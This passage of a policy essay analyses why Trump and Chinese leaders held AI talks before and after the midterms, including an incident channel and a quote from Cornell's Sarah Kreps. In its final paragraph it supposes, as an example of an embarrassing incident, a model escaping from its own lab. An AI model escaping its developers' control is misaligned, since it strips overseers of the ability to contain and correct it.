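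Domestic politics gave Trump reasons both to talk and to refuse limits. ABC News reports growing public concern about catastrophic risks before the summit, which took place six weeks before the midterm elections. Sun thinks Trump's wish to look like a "peace president" made room for cooperation on military AI. Talks with China also let him show concern without imposing rules on American companies. The elections don't fully explain the talks, because he continued them in Shenzhen two weeks after the vote.

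Perhaps these were only gestures that required little of either government. That would explain why neither published a definition of an incident, gave up a weapon or slowed work on a model. It doesn't explain why they chose AI for the gesture after Trump had spent a year calling for American dominance in it. The most likely explanation is that fear of cyberattacks and accidents put AI on the agenda, the trade talks provided the negotiators and the occasion, and both leaders agreed only to what required little of them.

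Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Low-risk steps could still lead to riskier ones. If officials used the incident channel to report something embarrassing, such as a model that had escaped from one of their own labs, they would show they were willing to accept embarrassment to earn the other side's trust.
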